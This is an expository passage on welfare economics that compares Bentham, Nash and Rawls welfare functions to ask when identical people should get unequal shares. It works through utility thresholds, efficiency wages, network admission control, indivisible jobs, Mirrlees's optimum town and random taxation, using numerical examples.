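Mathematicians call the condition on u ρ-concavity, with ρ in place of p. Koenker and Mizera (2010), in *Quasi-concave density estimation*, take the definition from a 1972 article by Avriel. A non-negative function is ρ-concave if its value at any weighted average of two points is at least the power mean of order ρ of its values at those points, with the same weights. Concave functions are 1-concave, log-concave functions are 0-concave, and quasi-concavity is the limiting case as ρ goes to minus infinity. A function that is ρ-concave for one value of ρ is also ρ-concave for every lower value, because the power mean never falls as its order rises.

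Economists have also used this hierarchy to study voting. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can beat the mean voter's favourite outcome when a 64% majority is required. Koenker and Mizera explain that the ρ-concave function in that setting is a density, which describes how common each position is among voters. The inequality is the same as the one for utility, but it limits how voters' opinions are spread out rather than how much anyone gains from a good.

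### Choosing the zero for the Nash function

Whether the Nash function favours averaging can depend on which state is assigned zero utility. Suppose that utility is x² + 25 instead of x². The product of utilities is then 125 × 25 = 3,125 for shares of 10 and 0, and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for equal shares. The Nash function favoured equal shares when utility was x², but it now favours giving everything to one person, even though adding 25 does not change the extra utility from each unit.

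Adding the same amount to everyone's utility can change the Nash ranking, but not the Bentham or Rawls ranking. Adding 25, for example, raises every two-person sum by 50 and every minimum by 25. Endriss points out that the Bentham ranking stays the same even if each person's zero moves by a different amount, whereas the Rawls ranking can change. This difference doesn't matter when people are alike, because they have the same utility function and their zeros move together.

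With utility x² + c, the Nash function ranks 5 and 5 equal to 10 and 0 when c = 12.5, and favours 10 and 0 for any larger c. When there is less to divide, it favours the unequal division at a smaller c. For example, if c = 1 and there is one unit to divide, the product of utilities is 2 when one person has it all and about 1.56 when two people share it equally.

Expanding the product shows why the zero matters:

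(u₁ + c)(u₂ + c) = c² + c(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂.

The first term is the same for every outcome. When c is large, the second term outweighs the third, so the Nash function ranks outcomes almost exactly as the Bentham function does. If u is not concave, separating people raises the sum of utilities for some pair of states, and it also raises the product if the zero is low enough. If u is concave, it stays concave when a constant is added, so averaging never lowers the product, wherever the zero is. Concavity is therefore also the right condition for the Nash function if the result has to hold for every choice of zero that keeps utility positive.

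Kaneko and Nakamura set the zero at "one of the worst states for all individuals that we may imagine" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). Their example is the death of every member of society.

This rule makes the result depend on what people are dividing. If the ten units are food and someone with none would starve, having nothing is close to the worst state, so c is small. With utility x² + c, the Nash function then favours equal shares. If the units are luxuries, someone with none is still far better off than if everyone were dead, so c is large and the Nash function favours giving all ten to one person.

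Moulin's convention leads to a different answer. In most of the textbook's examples, zero is the lowest utility feasible in the problem, and utility comes only from the goods being divided, not from the rest of a person's life. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, also give the division of a single good as a case where zero is a natural lower limit for utility. On this convention, x² + 25 becomes x² again, and the Nash function favours equal shares of luxuries as well as food. So two people can agree on the Nash function and on how much everyone gains from each unit, but disagree about equal shares because only one of them counts the rest of people's lives.

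Setting the zero at the utility of having nothing stops the Nash function from favouring a division that leaves someone with nothing, but the function can still favour a very unequal one. With utility exp(x²/10) − 1, the product of utilities is 0 for shares of 10 and 0, about 125 for 5 and 5, and about 346 for 9 and 1.

### The Debreu-Koopmans theorem

The Bentham condition is closely related to a theorem that Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans published in 1982. Their theorem concerns total utility as a function of everyone's states, and it also applies to people who are not alike.

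Mathematicians usually state the theorem for quasi-convex functions, which are quasi-concave functions with their signs reversed. Put in terms of utility, it concerns a sum

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

in which each person's state xᵢ can vary separately over an open convex set with finitely many dimensions, and none of the functions fᵢ is constant. If the sum f is quasi-concave, then all the functions fᵢ are continuous, and all but at most one of them are concave. If there is an exception, the others have to be concave in a strict sense.

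Two like people have the same utility function, so one cannot be an exception without the other, and the function must be concave. A shorter argument is enough for them. Giving x to Ann and y to Bob produces the same total utility as swapping their states. If total utility is quasi-concave, the average of these two allocations, which puts both people at the midpoint, must have at least that total, which is the midpoint inequality again. The theorem is much harder to prove because it covers unlike people, for whom swapping states can change the total.

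A sum of quasi-concave utilities need not be quasi-concave. The function x² is quasi-concave for positive amounts, but the sum of two squares in the earlier example is not. The Rawls function is quasi-concave if each person's utility is, because the smaller utility is at least a given level exactly when both utilities are. For the Nash function, the theorem applies to the logarithms of the utilities, so at most one person's utility can fail to be log-concave.

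An index introduced by Debreu and Koopmans determines how far the exception can depart from concavity. *Decomposable sums and their implications on naturally quasiconvex risk measures* (Ararat, Bilir and Mastrogiacomo, 2022) explains it for convex functions. With the signs reversed, the index of a function f is the highest λ for which e^(λf)/λ is concave. The index is at least zero exactly when f is concave. For two people, the sum is quasi-concave exactly when their indices add up to at least zero. If f is the logarithm of u, then e^(λf)/λ is u^λ/λ, so the index is the highest power p in the table above.

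Suppose Ann's utility from an amount a is a, and Bob's utility from an amount b is 1/(11 − b). Their highest powers are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so the Nash product a/(11 − b) is only just quasi-concave, even though Bob's utility is not log-concave. Equal shares are still not best, because Ann and Bob have different utility functions. With ten units to divide, the product is 0.91 if Ann gets everything and 0.83 if each gets 5.

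Ararat and colleagues extend the theorem to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which they need to study financial risk. In *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications*, Lara (2026) asks what remains true if every function in the sum is only quasi-convex. Lara considers the original theorem too restrictive for economics because it allows at most one person to have a utility function outside the required class.

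With the signs again reversed to suit utility, Lara finds that the sum is star quasi-concave if each person's utility has a maximum. This means that moving everyone in a straight line towards an allocation with the highest possible total never lowers the total. Lara applies the result to the additive Bergson-Samuelson function, which is the Bentham function.

But the result does not relax the Bentham condition for sharing a fixed amount. Each person's state can vary separately and resources are not limited, so the allocation with the highest total gives everyone their own best state. If utility is x² and nobody can have more than 10 units, that allocation is 10 units each. Moving from shares of 10 and 0 towards 10 and 10 raises the total, as Lara's result implies. Moving from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5, which is not a move towards 10 and 10, still halves the total from 100 to 50.

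## When utility is not concave: thresholds and unequal shares

Suppose ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are only forty units. If each got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this example in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), an essay against the view that economic equality is valuable in itself. He thought it would be "morally grotesque to insist upon equality" here.

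The ten people are alike and share a step utility function. If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, utility is 0 for any amount below five units and 1 from five units up. This function is not concave, because the utility of 2.5 units is 0, which is less than ½, the average of the utilities of 0 and 5 units. Frankfurt's case is therefore an example of what Hosoya says may happen without concavity, and it does not contradict the claim that concave utility favours averaging.

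### Frankfurt's objection to diminishing marginal utility

Bentham's argument for equality assumed that each further unit of wealth brings less happiness than the one before. Frankfurt denied that this is always so, and *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* (Chung, 2016) sets out his reasons. Some goods, such as classical music, bring more satisfaction after long exposure than at first, because people have to learn to appreciate them. Frankfurt called this "warming up". Similarly, when someone saves for an expensive thing that they want far more than anything cheaper, the last dollar of the price adds much more utility than any dollar before it. Frankfurt called such a point a utility threshold. He also gave the example of a collector who values a complete set of twenty different items more than twenty items that include duplicates.

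These examples show that utility need not be concave everywhere, but they weaken the case for equal incomes less than the case for equal shares of a medicine. People can spread money over time, whereas a patient who needs five units of medicine today cannot wait. Someone who puts aside $50 a month for a $600 purchase gets nothing from the savings for eleven months. If a permanent rise in income lets them save $100 a month, the wait falls from twelve months to six. A second rise of the same size, which lets them save $150, shortens it only to four. A threshold in what money buys is therefore compatible with diminishing returns to income.

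Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency is that what matters morally is whether people have enough. When there is too little to go round, he proposed giving enough to as many people as possible. This amounts to maximising the Bentham function when each person's utility is a step function that jumps at the point where they have enough.

Chung objects that the principle would not save eight people. Frankfurt defined having enough as having what it takes to be reasonably content, and said that someone with barely enough to live on does not have enough. Chung therefore gives each of the ten people two thresholds. All of them need 5 units to survive, but to be content they need 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units. Forty units can make at most six people content, with shares of 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The other four die, although the forty units could have kept eight people alive.

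A sum of utilities that counts both thresholds can avoid this result. Suppose survival is worth 1 and contentment adds s. Saving eight people at 5 units each is worth 8. Saving seven, of whom four are content, is worth 7 + 4s, and saving six, all content, is worth 6 + 6s. The sum favours saving eight if contentment adds less than a quarter of the value of survival, seven if it adds between a quarter and a half, and six if it adds more than a half. Maximising the number of people who have enough gives mere survival no value, so it leaves out this comparison.

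### Which welfare functions save the eight

With one threshold, at survival, the Bentham function is 8 if eight people live and 0 if everyone gets four units. The Rawls function is 0 in both cases, because the worst-off person dies in both. The Nash function is also 0 in both, because a single zero makes the product zero.

The Nash ranking again depends on where utility is set to zero. If death has a small positive utility d instead of 0, the product is d² when two people die and d¹⁰ when ten do. For d = 0.1, these products are 0.01 and 0.0000000001, so the Nash function ranks saving eight higher.

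The Rawls function stays indifferent, but leximin breaks the tie. It lines up the utilities in each outcome from lowest to highest and compares the two lists at the first place where they differ. In Frankfurt's case the lists are

- eight saved: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- equal shares: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The two outcomes first differ at the third-worst-off position, where saving eight gives 1 and equal shares give 0. Leximin therefore favours saving eight. So does every rule that meets the strong Pareto principle, because eight people gain and nobody loses, since the two who go without would have died under equal shares too.

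This makes Frankfurt's case easy, but the functions disagree if we change it slightly. Suppose four units keep a person barely alive, with a utility of 0.01, while five units still bring a utility of 1 and nothing still means death. Equal shares now give a total utility of 0.1, while giving five units each to eight people gives 8, so the Bentham function still favours the unequal division. But the Rawls function, leximin and the Nash function all favour equal shares, because the two people who receive nothing under the unequal division are now worse off than they would be with equal shares.

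### The concave envelope

When a utility function u is not concave, a general method for finding the division with the highest total utility uses the concave envelope of u, written û. This is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph looks like a string stretched tight over the graph of u.

Suppose that n people share R units, so that the average share is m = R/n. Then

u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) ≤ û(x₁) + … + û(xₙ) ≤ n × û(m).

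The first inequality holds because û is never below u. The second holds because û is concave, and equal shares give the highest total for a concave function. So no division can produce more than n × û(m).

Many utility functions with a threshold start at zero, rise slowly, then steeply, and finally level off. The envelope of such a function follows a straight line from the origin up to some amount x*, where the line just touches the graph of u, and follows u from then on. Utility per unit, u(x)/x, is highest at x*.

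If the average share is at least x*, then û(m) = u(m), and equal shares reach the limit. If it is less than x*, the way to reach the limit is to give x* to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest, which works exactly when R/x* is a whole number. Otherwise some of the resource is left over, but less than x*, so the total falls short of the limit by less than u(x*), however many people there are.

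In Frankfurt's case, x* is five units. The envelope is x/5 up to that amount and 1 beyond it. At the average share of four units its value is 0.8, so the total utility of ten people can be at most 8. Unequal shares reach this maximum by saving eight lives. With 49 units, everyone would still die under equal shares, while unequal shares would save nine people. Equal shares save all ten once there are 50 units.

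### An S-shaped utility function

The function u(x) = x²/(1 + x²) is smooth and has the same general shape. It is convex until x is about 0.58 and concave after that. Utility per unit is x/(1 + x²), which is highest at x = 1, so x* = 1. Ann and Bob both have this utility function.

| Units to share | Shares | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ and ½ | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
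| 4 | 4 and 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

With one unit to divide, the Bentham function favours giving it all to one person, while the Nash and Rawls functions favour equal shares. With four units, all three favour equal shares. The utility function u is the same in both cases, so the argument for giving Ann and Bob unequal shares depends on scarcity as well as on the shape of u.

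For two people, the Bentham total is highest when one person gets everything if there are fewer than √2 (about 1.41) units to share, and when shares are equal if there are more. Just below that threshold, a planner who tests only small changes from equal shares can wrongly conclude that equal shares are best. With 1.3 units, for example, equal shares give a total of 0.594. Shares of 0.75 and 0.55 lower the total to 0.592, but giving all 1.3 units to one person raises it to 0.628.

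Whether equal shares are best also depends on the size of the group. If Ann and Bob have 1.6 units, the average share is 0.8 and equal shares are best, with a total utility of 0.78 compared with 0.72 from giving everything to one of them. If a hundred people have 80 units, the average share is again 0.8, but giving one unit each to eighty of them produces a total of 40, compared with 39 from equal shares. Unequal shares do better in the larger group because each favoured person can receive almost exactly x*.

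A fairly mild concern for equality of utility removes the preference for separation. Adding up the square roots of utilities instead of the utilities is enough. The test from the power family shows that ½ is the highest power at which averaging never lowers welfare for this u, the same as for x². With one unit to share, the sum of square roots is 0.89 for equal shares and 0.71 when one person gets the whole unit.

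### Food and the capacity to work

Development economists have applied the same tangent to hunger. A body at rest uses energy, so a person who eats only enough to cover that need can do no work. Dasgupta (2015), in *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps*, treats the resting need as a fixed requirement and argues that sharing food equally in a poor household may put the whole family at risk, while feeding some members better ensures that at least one survives. He concludes that "Poverty can be a reason for inequality in the allocation of resources." He compares the household to two people adrift in a boat with food for one, and suggests that they toss a fair coin for it.

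Suppose a worker who eats c units of food can do √(c − 1) tasks a day, and none if c is 1 or less. Tasks per unit of food are highest at c = 2, where two units produce one task. If ten workers share ten units of food equally, they can do no tasks, because one unit covers only what a worker needs at rest. If five of them eat two units each, they do five tasks. With thirty units, equal shares of three allow about 14.1 tasks, while splitting the food equally among only nine workers allows about 13.7.

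Harvey Leibenstein explored the effect of this relationship on wages in the 1950s, and James Mirrlees and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory more thoroughly in the 1970s. Bliss and Stern (1978), in *Productivity, Wages and Nutrition*, explain the central result. An employer wants to pay as little as possible for each unit of work, not for each worker. If workers live on their wages, the wage that does this, called the efficiency wage, is where a straight line from the origin touches the curve relating work to consumption. The employer gains nothing by paying less, even if people would accept less, because their work would fall by a larger proportion than their pay. Bliss and Stern draw a curve that starts at a positive level of consumption and steepens before it flattens, but they note that either feature alone is enough for the argument.

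In Dasgupta's version of the market, the outcome depends on how productive the land and other resources are. If productivity is low, employers hire only some of the workers at the efficiency wage. The rest live off common land or informal work, though they are identical to those hired. If productivity is high, everyone has a job at the same wage, which is above the efficiency wage. These two cases correspond to one unit and four units in the S-shaped example. Because employers in this model maximise profit rather than welfare, the model explains why like people may end up in unlike states but does not show that they should. The household example comes closer to a moral argument, because the family's survival depends on how much work its members can do.

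The same theory can also favour moving people closer together. Suppose a worker in the numerical example gets half a unit of food from a plot of land. The wage that minimises the employer's cost per task is then 1 unit. At that wage the worker eats 1.5 units and does 0.71 tasks, so each task costs about 1.41 units, compared with 2 for a worker without land. Bliss and Stern show that an employer who can hire both kinds of worker takes on everyone with land first, so owning a little land can determine whether someone gets a job.

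In *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment*, Dasgupta and Ray (1987) find that in an economy with moderate total assets, certain transfers that make asset ownership more equal raise output and reduce both unemployment and undernourishment. A threshold in the effect of food therefore does not imply that inequality of wealth is useful, because some people may fall short of the threshold only because others own so much.

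It is less clear how often families or employers face this problem. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, an S-shaped curve can create a poverty trap only if income strongly affects nutrition and nutrition strongly affects productivity, and whether the curve has that shape is an empirical question. The lecture also gives discrimination against girls as a reason families may share food unequally, so unequal meals alone are not evidence of a threshold.

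In *Nutrition and Risk Sharing within the Household*, Dubois and Ligon tested whether food's effect on productivity explains how families divide it, using data on what individual members of farm households in the Philippines ate. If a family shared its risks fully and food had no effect on later work, an unexpected change in one member's earnings should not change that member's share of the food. They found that it did, and that the effect of nutrition on productivity could explain only part of this response.

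### Refusing calls on a crowded network

In the 1990s, engineers faced the same question about the internet. When too many people use a link at once, the network can give everyone a smaller share of its capacity or turn some people away. Shenker (1995), in *Fundamental Design Issues for the Future Internet*, proposed choosing the option with the higher total utility, which is the Bentham function.

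Suppose that n identical users share a link of capacity B equally, and that a user with capacity b has utility U(b). Anyone who is turned away has a utility of zero. Total utility is then

V(n) = n × U(B/n).

If U is strictly concave everywhere, V rises with every extra user, so the network should admit everyone. If U curves upwards near zero, total utility peaks at some number of users, and the network should refuse any more. For example, if U(b) = b^p, total utility is proportional to n^(1−p). It grows without limit as users join if p is less than 1, but is highest with a single user if p is greater than 1.

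Since n = B/b, total utility equals B × U(b)/b, so the best number of users is the one that maximises utility per unit of capacity. The best share b is again where a line from the origin is tangent to the utility curve. With the S-shaped function above, each user should have one unit.

Shenker used this result to explain why internet and telephone engineers had long disagreed about whether a network should refuse users. Email and file transfer work better with more capacity, but with diminishing returns, so the engineers who built the internet for these uses had no reason to refuse anyone. A traditional telephone call fails without a fixed amount of capacity, so telephone engineers had good reason to refuse calls when a line was full.

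Chiu and Tam, in *Fairness of Traffic Controls for Inelastic Flows in the Internet*, also find that equal sharing need not maximise total utility when flows are inelastic, meaning they cannot easily adjust to less capacity. Admission control, which refuses some flows and serves the others properly, may achieve higher total utility.

The argument for refusing some users relies on adding utilities. If a smaller share still gives each user a little utility, and a refused user gets none, the Nash and Rawls functions rank admitting everyone above refusing some. They rank the two equally only when admitting everyone would make every call fail.

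### Thresholds that are not sharp

The loss from equal shares depends on how sharp the threshold is. In *Best-Effort versus Reservations*, Breslau and Shenker compare a rigid application, which needs one unit of capacity and is useless with less, with an adaptive one, whose quality declines gradually. The adaptive application has the utility function 1 − exp(−b²/(κ + b)), where b is the capacity it receives and κ = 0.62086. On a link with 100 units of capacity, total utility is highest with 100 users for both applications. If the link admits everyone, total utility is as follows:

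| Users | Rigid application | Adaptive application |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 46.0 |
| 120 | 0 | 45.6 |
| 150 | 0 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 0 | 40.0 |

Admitting twice the ideal number of users destroys all the value of the rigid application but only about 13% of the value of the adaptive one. Both functions curve upwards at low capacity, so the Bentham function favours refusing some users in both cases. But for adaptive applications the gain may be too small to justify adding a mechanism for refusing users.

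Another way to avoid refusing anyone is to build more capacity. Shenker expected this to be too expensive, because a few users with very heavy demands would make the total load unpredictable. Three years later, Breslau and Shenker let the number of users vary at random and found that critics of refusal were largely right under many conditions. They admit they were biased in favour of letting users reserve capacity, which makes this concession more persuasive. They also found conditions in which a network that could refuse users kept a significant advantage however cheap capacity became.

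Hunger has no perfectly sharp threshold either, at least in the short run. In Dasgupta's model, a person who takes in less energy than they use draws on stored energy and collapses only when the store falls to a critical level. People can therefore share food equally for a while even if the ration would eventually kill them, and this may be the best plan if more food is on its way.

### Thresholds that the planner does not know

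Frankfurt's example stipulates that everyone needs exactly five units. A real planner would rarely know people's exact needs. Shenker admits that there was little hard evidence for the exact shape of his utility curves and offers only conjectures.

Uncertainty about a threshold changes the best division. If the planner wants to save as many people as possible on average, the probability that a given dose is enough takes the place of u. This probability can be concave in the dose even though each person's true utility function is a step. In every row of the following table, the planner has forty units for ten people and expects the threshold to be five units on average. The rows differ in how sure the planner is of the threshold.

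| What the planner believes about the threshold | Saved by 4 units each | Saved by 5 each for eight people | Saved by 6 each for six people and 4 for a seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 5 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A dose of x is enough with probability 1 − e^(−x/5) | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

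A little uncertainty makes the best division more unequal. In the second row, five units are enough only half the time, so it is better to give fewer people a safe dose. With more uncertainty, the advantage of unequal shares disappears. In the third row, each further unit adds the same chance of survival up to ten units, so all three divisions save four people on average. In the last row, low thresholds are more likely than high ones, so each further unit adds less than the one before, and equal shares save the most.

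The probability of survival is a concave function of the dose when higher thresholds are never more likely than lower ones. A planner who is fairly confident that people need about five units thinks a threshold near five is more likely than a much lower one, and so still has reason to favour unequal shares. But if the planner knows only that some people recover on very little, and that fewer and fewer need each larger dose, the forty units should be divided equally.

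## Jobs and places that cannot be divided

A planner can divide food equally between two people, but cannot always divide a job that way. If a village needs one full-time soldier, one villager will be a soldier and the rest will be civilians. Like people then end up in unlike states, even if utility has no threshold and each extra unit of food adds less utility than the one before.

The proof that concave utility favours averaging does not apply here, because no one can be halfway between a full-time soldier and a civilian. The planner can only choose how to divide the goods between the soldier and the civilian.

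### One soldier, one civilian and ten units

Ann and Bob are alike and have ten units of a good between them. One of them must be a soldier. A civilian with c units has a utility of √c and a soldier with c units has √c − 1, so being a soldier lowers either person's utility by 1, however much they consume. The soldier gets s units and the civilian gets 10 − s.

**Bentham.** Total utility is √s − 1 + √(10 − s). It is highest when a small extra amount would add as much to the soldier's utility as to the civilian's, so 1/(2√s) = 1/(2√(10 − s)), which gives s = 5. The 1 does not affect the best split because it is the same for every division of the goods.

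The Nash product is (√s − 1) × √(10 − s). At its maximum, a small extra amount would raise either person's utility by the same percentage, so 1/(2√s(√s − 1)) = 1/(2(10 − s)). This simplifies to 2s − √s − 10 = 0, a quadratic in √s whose positive solution is 2.5, so the soldier gets 6.25 units.

The soldier is worse off at equal shares, so a Rawlsian planner raises the soldier's share until the utilities are equal. Squaring both sides of √s − 1 = √(10 − s) gives 2s − 2√s − 9 = 0. The positive solution is √s = (1 + √19)/2, or about 2.68, so the soldier gets about 7.18 units.

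| | Soldier's share | Civilian's share | Soldier's utility | Civilian's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | 5 | 5 | 1.24 | 2.24 | 3.47 |
| Nash | 6.25 | 3.75 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 3.44 |
| Rawls | 7.18 | 2.82 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.36 |

The soldier gets nothing extra for the worse job under the Bentham function, full compensation under the Rawls function, and partial compensation under the Nash function. The Nash split again depends on where zero utility is set. If it is set one unit lower, the soldier gets 6 units and the civilian 4, and the split approaches 5 and 5 as the zero is lowered further.

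The shares in the first row are equal only because soldiering lowers utility without changing what an extra unit is worth. If soldiering instead halved the enjoyment of everything a person consumes, so that the soldier's utility was ½√c, the Bentham function would give the soldier 2 units and the civilian 8. The person with the worse job would then also get less to eat.

If Ann and Bob could each serve half the time and lose half as much utility as a full-time soldier, both could have 5 units and a utility of √5 − ½, or 1.74. Total utility would be the same as in the first row of the table, and the Nash and Rawls functions would both be higher than under any split with one full-time soldier. Like states would then be acceptable under all three functions.

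Training is one reason dividing a job may be wasteful. Suppose a town needs 120 hours of skilled work and each worker needs 10 hours of training. Twelve people working 10 hours each need 120 hours of training, while ten people working 12 hours each need only 100. Stiglitz (1981), in *Utilitarianism and Horizontal Equity*, analyses a model of this kind with two types of job, only one of which requires training. At the Bentham optimum, the trained workers work harder and have lower utility than identical people in the other job.

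If people could choose their jobs freely, the village would reach the Rawls split rather than the Bentham outcome. Nobody would volunteer to be a soldier at equal pay, so the village would have to raise the soldier's pay until both jobs were equally attractive. Stiglitz points out more generally that identical workers end up with equal utility when they can move between jobs. He says the market in such cases is too egalitarian to maximize the sum of utilities.

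### Mirrlees's town

The best-known example concerns homes. In "The Optimum Town" (1972), James Mirrlees studied how a planner who maximises the sum of utilities would house identical people at different distances from a town centre. He found that the planner would in general give them different utilities, which Arnott (1976), in *A Simple Exposition of Inequality in the Optimum Town*, calls the article's most remarkable result. Mirrlees assumed that people care directly about where they live, but according to Berliant, Papageorgiou and Wang (1987), in *On Welfare Theory and Urban Economics*, the result also holds in the standard model of a city, where distance matters only because commuting is costly.

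Each household in that model has one home, and its members commute to the centre. *The Basic Model*, a chapter on residential land use, shows that the Bentham optimum gives every household the same marginal utility from ordinary goods. Land is more valuable near the centre, so households further out get more of it. If land is a normal good, which people want more of as they get richer, utility rises with distance from the centre. Arnott credits this result to John Riley and adds that utility falls with distance if land is an inferior good, which richer people want less of.

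Arnott and Riley used an example like the following in 1977. Suppose a street has two plots, Ann's next to the centre and Bob's just beyond hers. Each commutes from the middle of their plot, at a cost of one unit of goods per unit of distance. Together they have 42 units of goods for consumption and commuting, and land is otherwise free. Each has the strictly concave utility function √z + √h, where z is goods consumed and h is the length of the plot.

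Making Ann's plot one unit longer adds half a unit to her own commute and a whole unit to Bob's, because it pushes him further out. It therefore costs 1.5 units of goods. Making Bob's plot one unit longer adds half a unit to his commute and nothing to Ann's, so it costs only 0.5. The planner's constraint is

z₁ + z₂ + 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 42,

where 1 stands for Ann and 2 for Bob. At the Bentham optimum, a small amount of goods adds the same utility whichever of the four uses it goes to. So both consume the same z, and √h equals √z divided by the cost of land. The solution is 9 units of goods each, with plots of length 4 for Ann and 36 for Bob. The other two functions give less unequal results:

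| | Ann's goods and land | Bob's goods and land | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | 9 and 4 | 9 and 36 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Nash | 12.6 and 5.6 | 7 and 28 | 5.92 | 7.94 |
| Rawls | 16.2 and 7.2 | 5 and 20 | 6.71 | 6.71 |

In the soldier example, the Bentham function did not compensate the person in the worse position. In the town, it even gives more to Bob, because land costs less where he lives. In 1973, Riley found the same pattern with the product of utilities, and Avinash Dixit found that the Rawls function gives everyone equal utility.

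Equal utility is hard to obtain from any other function. At the Rawls allocation, a small extra amount of goods adds 1.8 times as much utility for Bob as for Ann. If W is symmetric and has no kinks, it treats a small transfer between two equally well-off people as the Bentham function does, so moving some goods from Ann to Bob raises W. *The Basic Model* points out that a kink can prevent this. In the example, W would have to weight the worse-off person's utility at least 1.8 times as heavily as the better-off person's. A larger difference in the cost of land would require a sharper kink, and only the Rawls function, which gives no weight to the better-off person's utility, gives equal utility however large the difference is.

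According to Berliant and colleagues, David Wildasin stated the general condition in 1986: unequal treatment arises when the marginal utility of income varies with location in market equilibrium. Because people can move, a market gives identical people equal utility wherever they live, but an extra dollar can still be more useful to them in some places than in others. *Unpacking Aggregate Welfare in a Spatial Economy* (2024) lists this difference as one of three reasons why market allocations fail to maximise households' expected utility. The other two are side effects such as congestion, and the way people's moves affect the government's budget.

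Data on where people choose to live can show whether an extra dollar is worth more in some places only under strong assumptions. *Optimal Place-Based Transfers using Measured Geographic Variation in the Marginal Utility*, a preliminary draft by Alam, Davis and Gregory (2025), reports a survey that asked people directly. Each respondent named four American metropolitan areas where they might realistically live and picked the one where a permanent raise of $5,000 would benefit them most. They then said how large a raise would benefit them equally in each of the other three.

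These answers compare one person with the same person elsewhere, so they come as close as a survey can to comparing like people. Holding income fixed, respondents valued extra money less in places with expensive housing, as the street example predicts. Areas also differed in how much a planner should value an extra dollar. Nearly half of that variation came from differences within the same person or skill group, and the rest came from differences in who lives where.

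The inequality in Mirrlees's town would disappear if people could live in more than one place. Suppose Ann and Bob take the Bentham allocation and swap homes every year at no cost. Each then has an average utility of 7, more than the 6.71 each gets when the planner keeps them equally well off at every moment. Stiglitz notes that such rotation could equalise lifetime utility in the town but not in the case of training, because everyone who took a turn at the skilled job would have to be trained.

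### Taxing identical people at different rates

Money is easy to divide, and concavity guarantees equal tax treatment in the simple case where the government takes fixed sums from two like people with equal incomes. Stiglitz suspected that economists had generalised from cases like this because their training led them to expect every well-behaved problem to be concave.

Most taxes fall on what people earn or buy, and people respond by earning or buying less. Suppose Ann and Bob can each buy up to two units of a good. The first unit adds 10 to a person's utility and the second adds 3, and part of a unit adds a proportional amount. Before tax, it takes one hour of work to buy each unit, and each hour of work lowers utility by 1. Utility is therefore concave in goods and hours. The government has to raise revenue worth ten hours of work by taxing the good.

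A person buys both units if the tax is at most 2 hours per unit. At any higher rate, the second unit is not worth buying. Equal rates of 2 raise only eight hours, so equal treatment requires a rate of 5, at which Ann and Bob buy one unit each. The government could instead charge Ann 2 and Bob 6. Ann would then buy two units and pay four hours in tax, and Bob would buy one unit and pay six.

| | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
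|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 5 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Rates of 2 and 6 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| A fixed charge of five hours each | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |

Unequal rates raise both the sum and the product of utilities, because Ann keeps buying her second unit while Bob pays more tax on a unit he would buy anyway. If a fair draw decided who paid the higher rate, each would have an expected utility of 5 instead of 4.

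This is consistent with the proof about averaging, because a tax on purchases cannot bring people to the average. Under the unequal rates, Ann has two units and works six hours, and Bob has one unit and works seven. If each had 1.5 units and worked 6.5 hours, each would have a utility of 5, and none of the three functions would be lower. But the tax would then have to be 3.33 hours per unit, and at that rate people buy only one unit.

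Stiglitz's conditions for unequal rates all appear in the example:

- The government cannot rely on fixed charges. In a world of identical people it would use them, as the last row of the table suggests. Real governments tax earnings and purchases because people differ in their ability to earn, which officials cannot observe directly.
- It needs enough revenue. With no revenue to raise, unequal rates never help, and in the example equal rates are best for any total up to eight hours.
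- The excess burden of the tax, which is the taxpayer's loss beyond the revenue collected, rises more and more slowly as revenue rises. In the example it jumps from 0 to 2 when a person gives up the second unit, and then stays there.

Stiglitz proves that when people know their tax rate before deciding how much to work, the best scheme never needs more than two rates. The scheme may also have to limit insurance, because people who could fully insure against the high rate would behave as if everyone faced the same rate.

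He also considers people who learn their tax rate only after they have done the work, as when the authorities check returns at random. Some of them will work more in case the rate turns out to be high. Their extra work raises revenue, so the average rate can be lower, and everyone's expected utility may rise even though they dislike risk. The gain depends on this extra work and is more likely when the government needs a lot of revenue.

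Random taxes can also help a government distinguish people of high and low ability more efficiently, and Stiglitz says the conditions for this are much weaker. *Randomization in Optimal Income-Tax Schedules* (1995) studies an economy with two classes of people and gives an example in which the gains are large. It also finds a condition under which randomisation can benefit people without treating equals unequally.

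### Equal goods, equal states or equal utilities

When Ann and Bob only had ten units of one good to divide, equal goods meant equal states and equal utilities. In the soldier example there is also a job to fill, and no split of the goods puts them in like states, because a state includes a person's job. The Bentham split gives them equal goods but leaves their utilities unequal, while the Rawls split equalises their utilities by giving them different amounts of goods.

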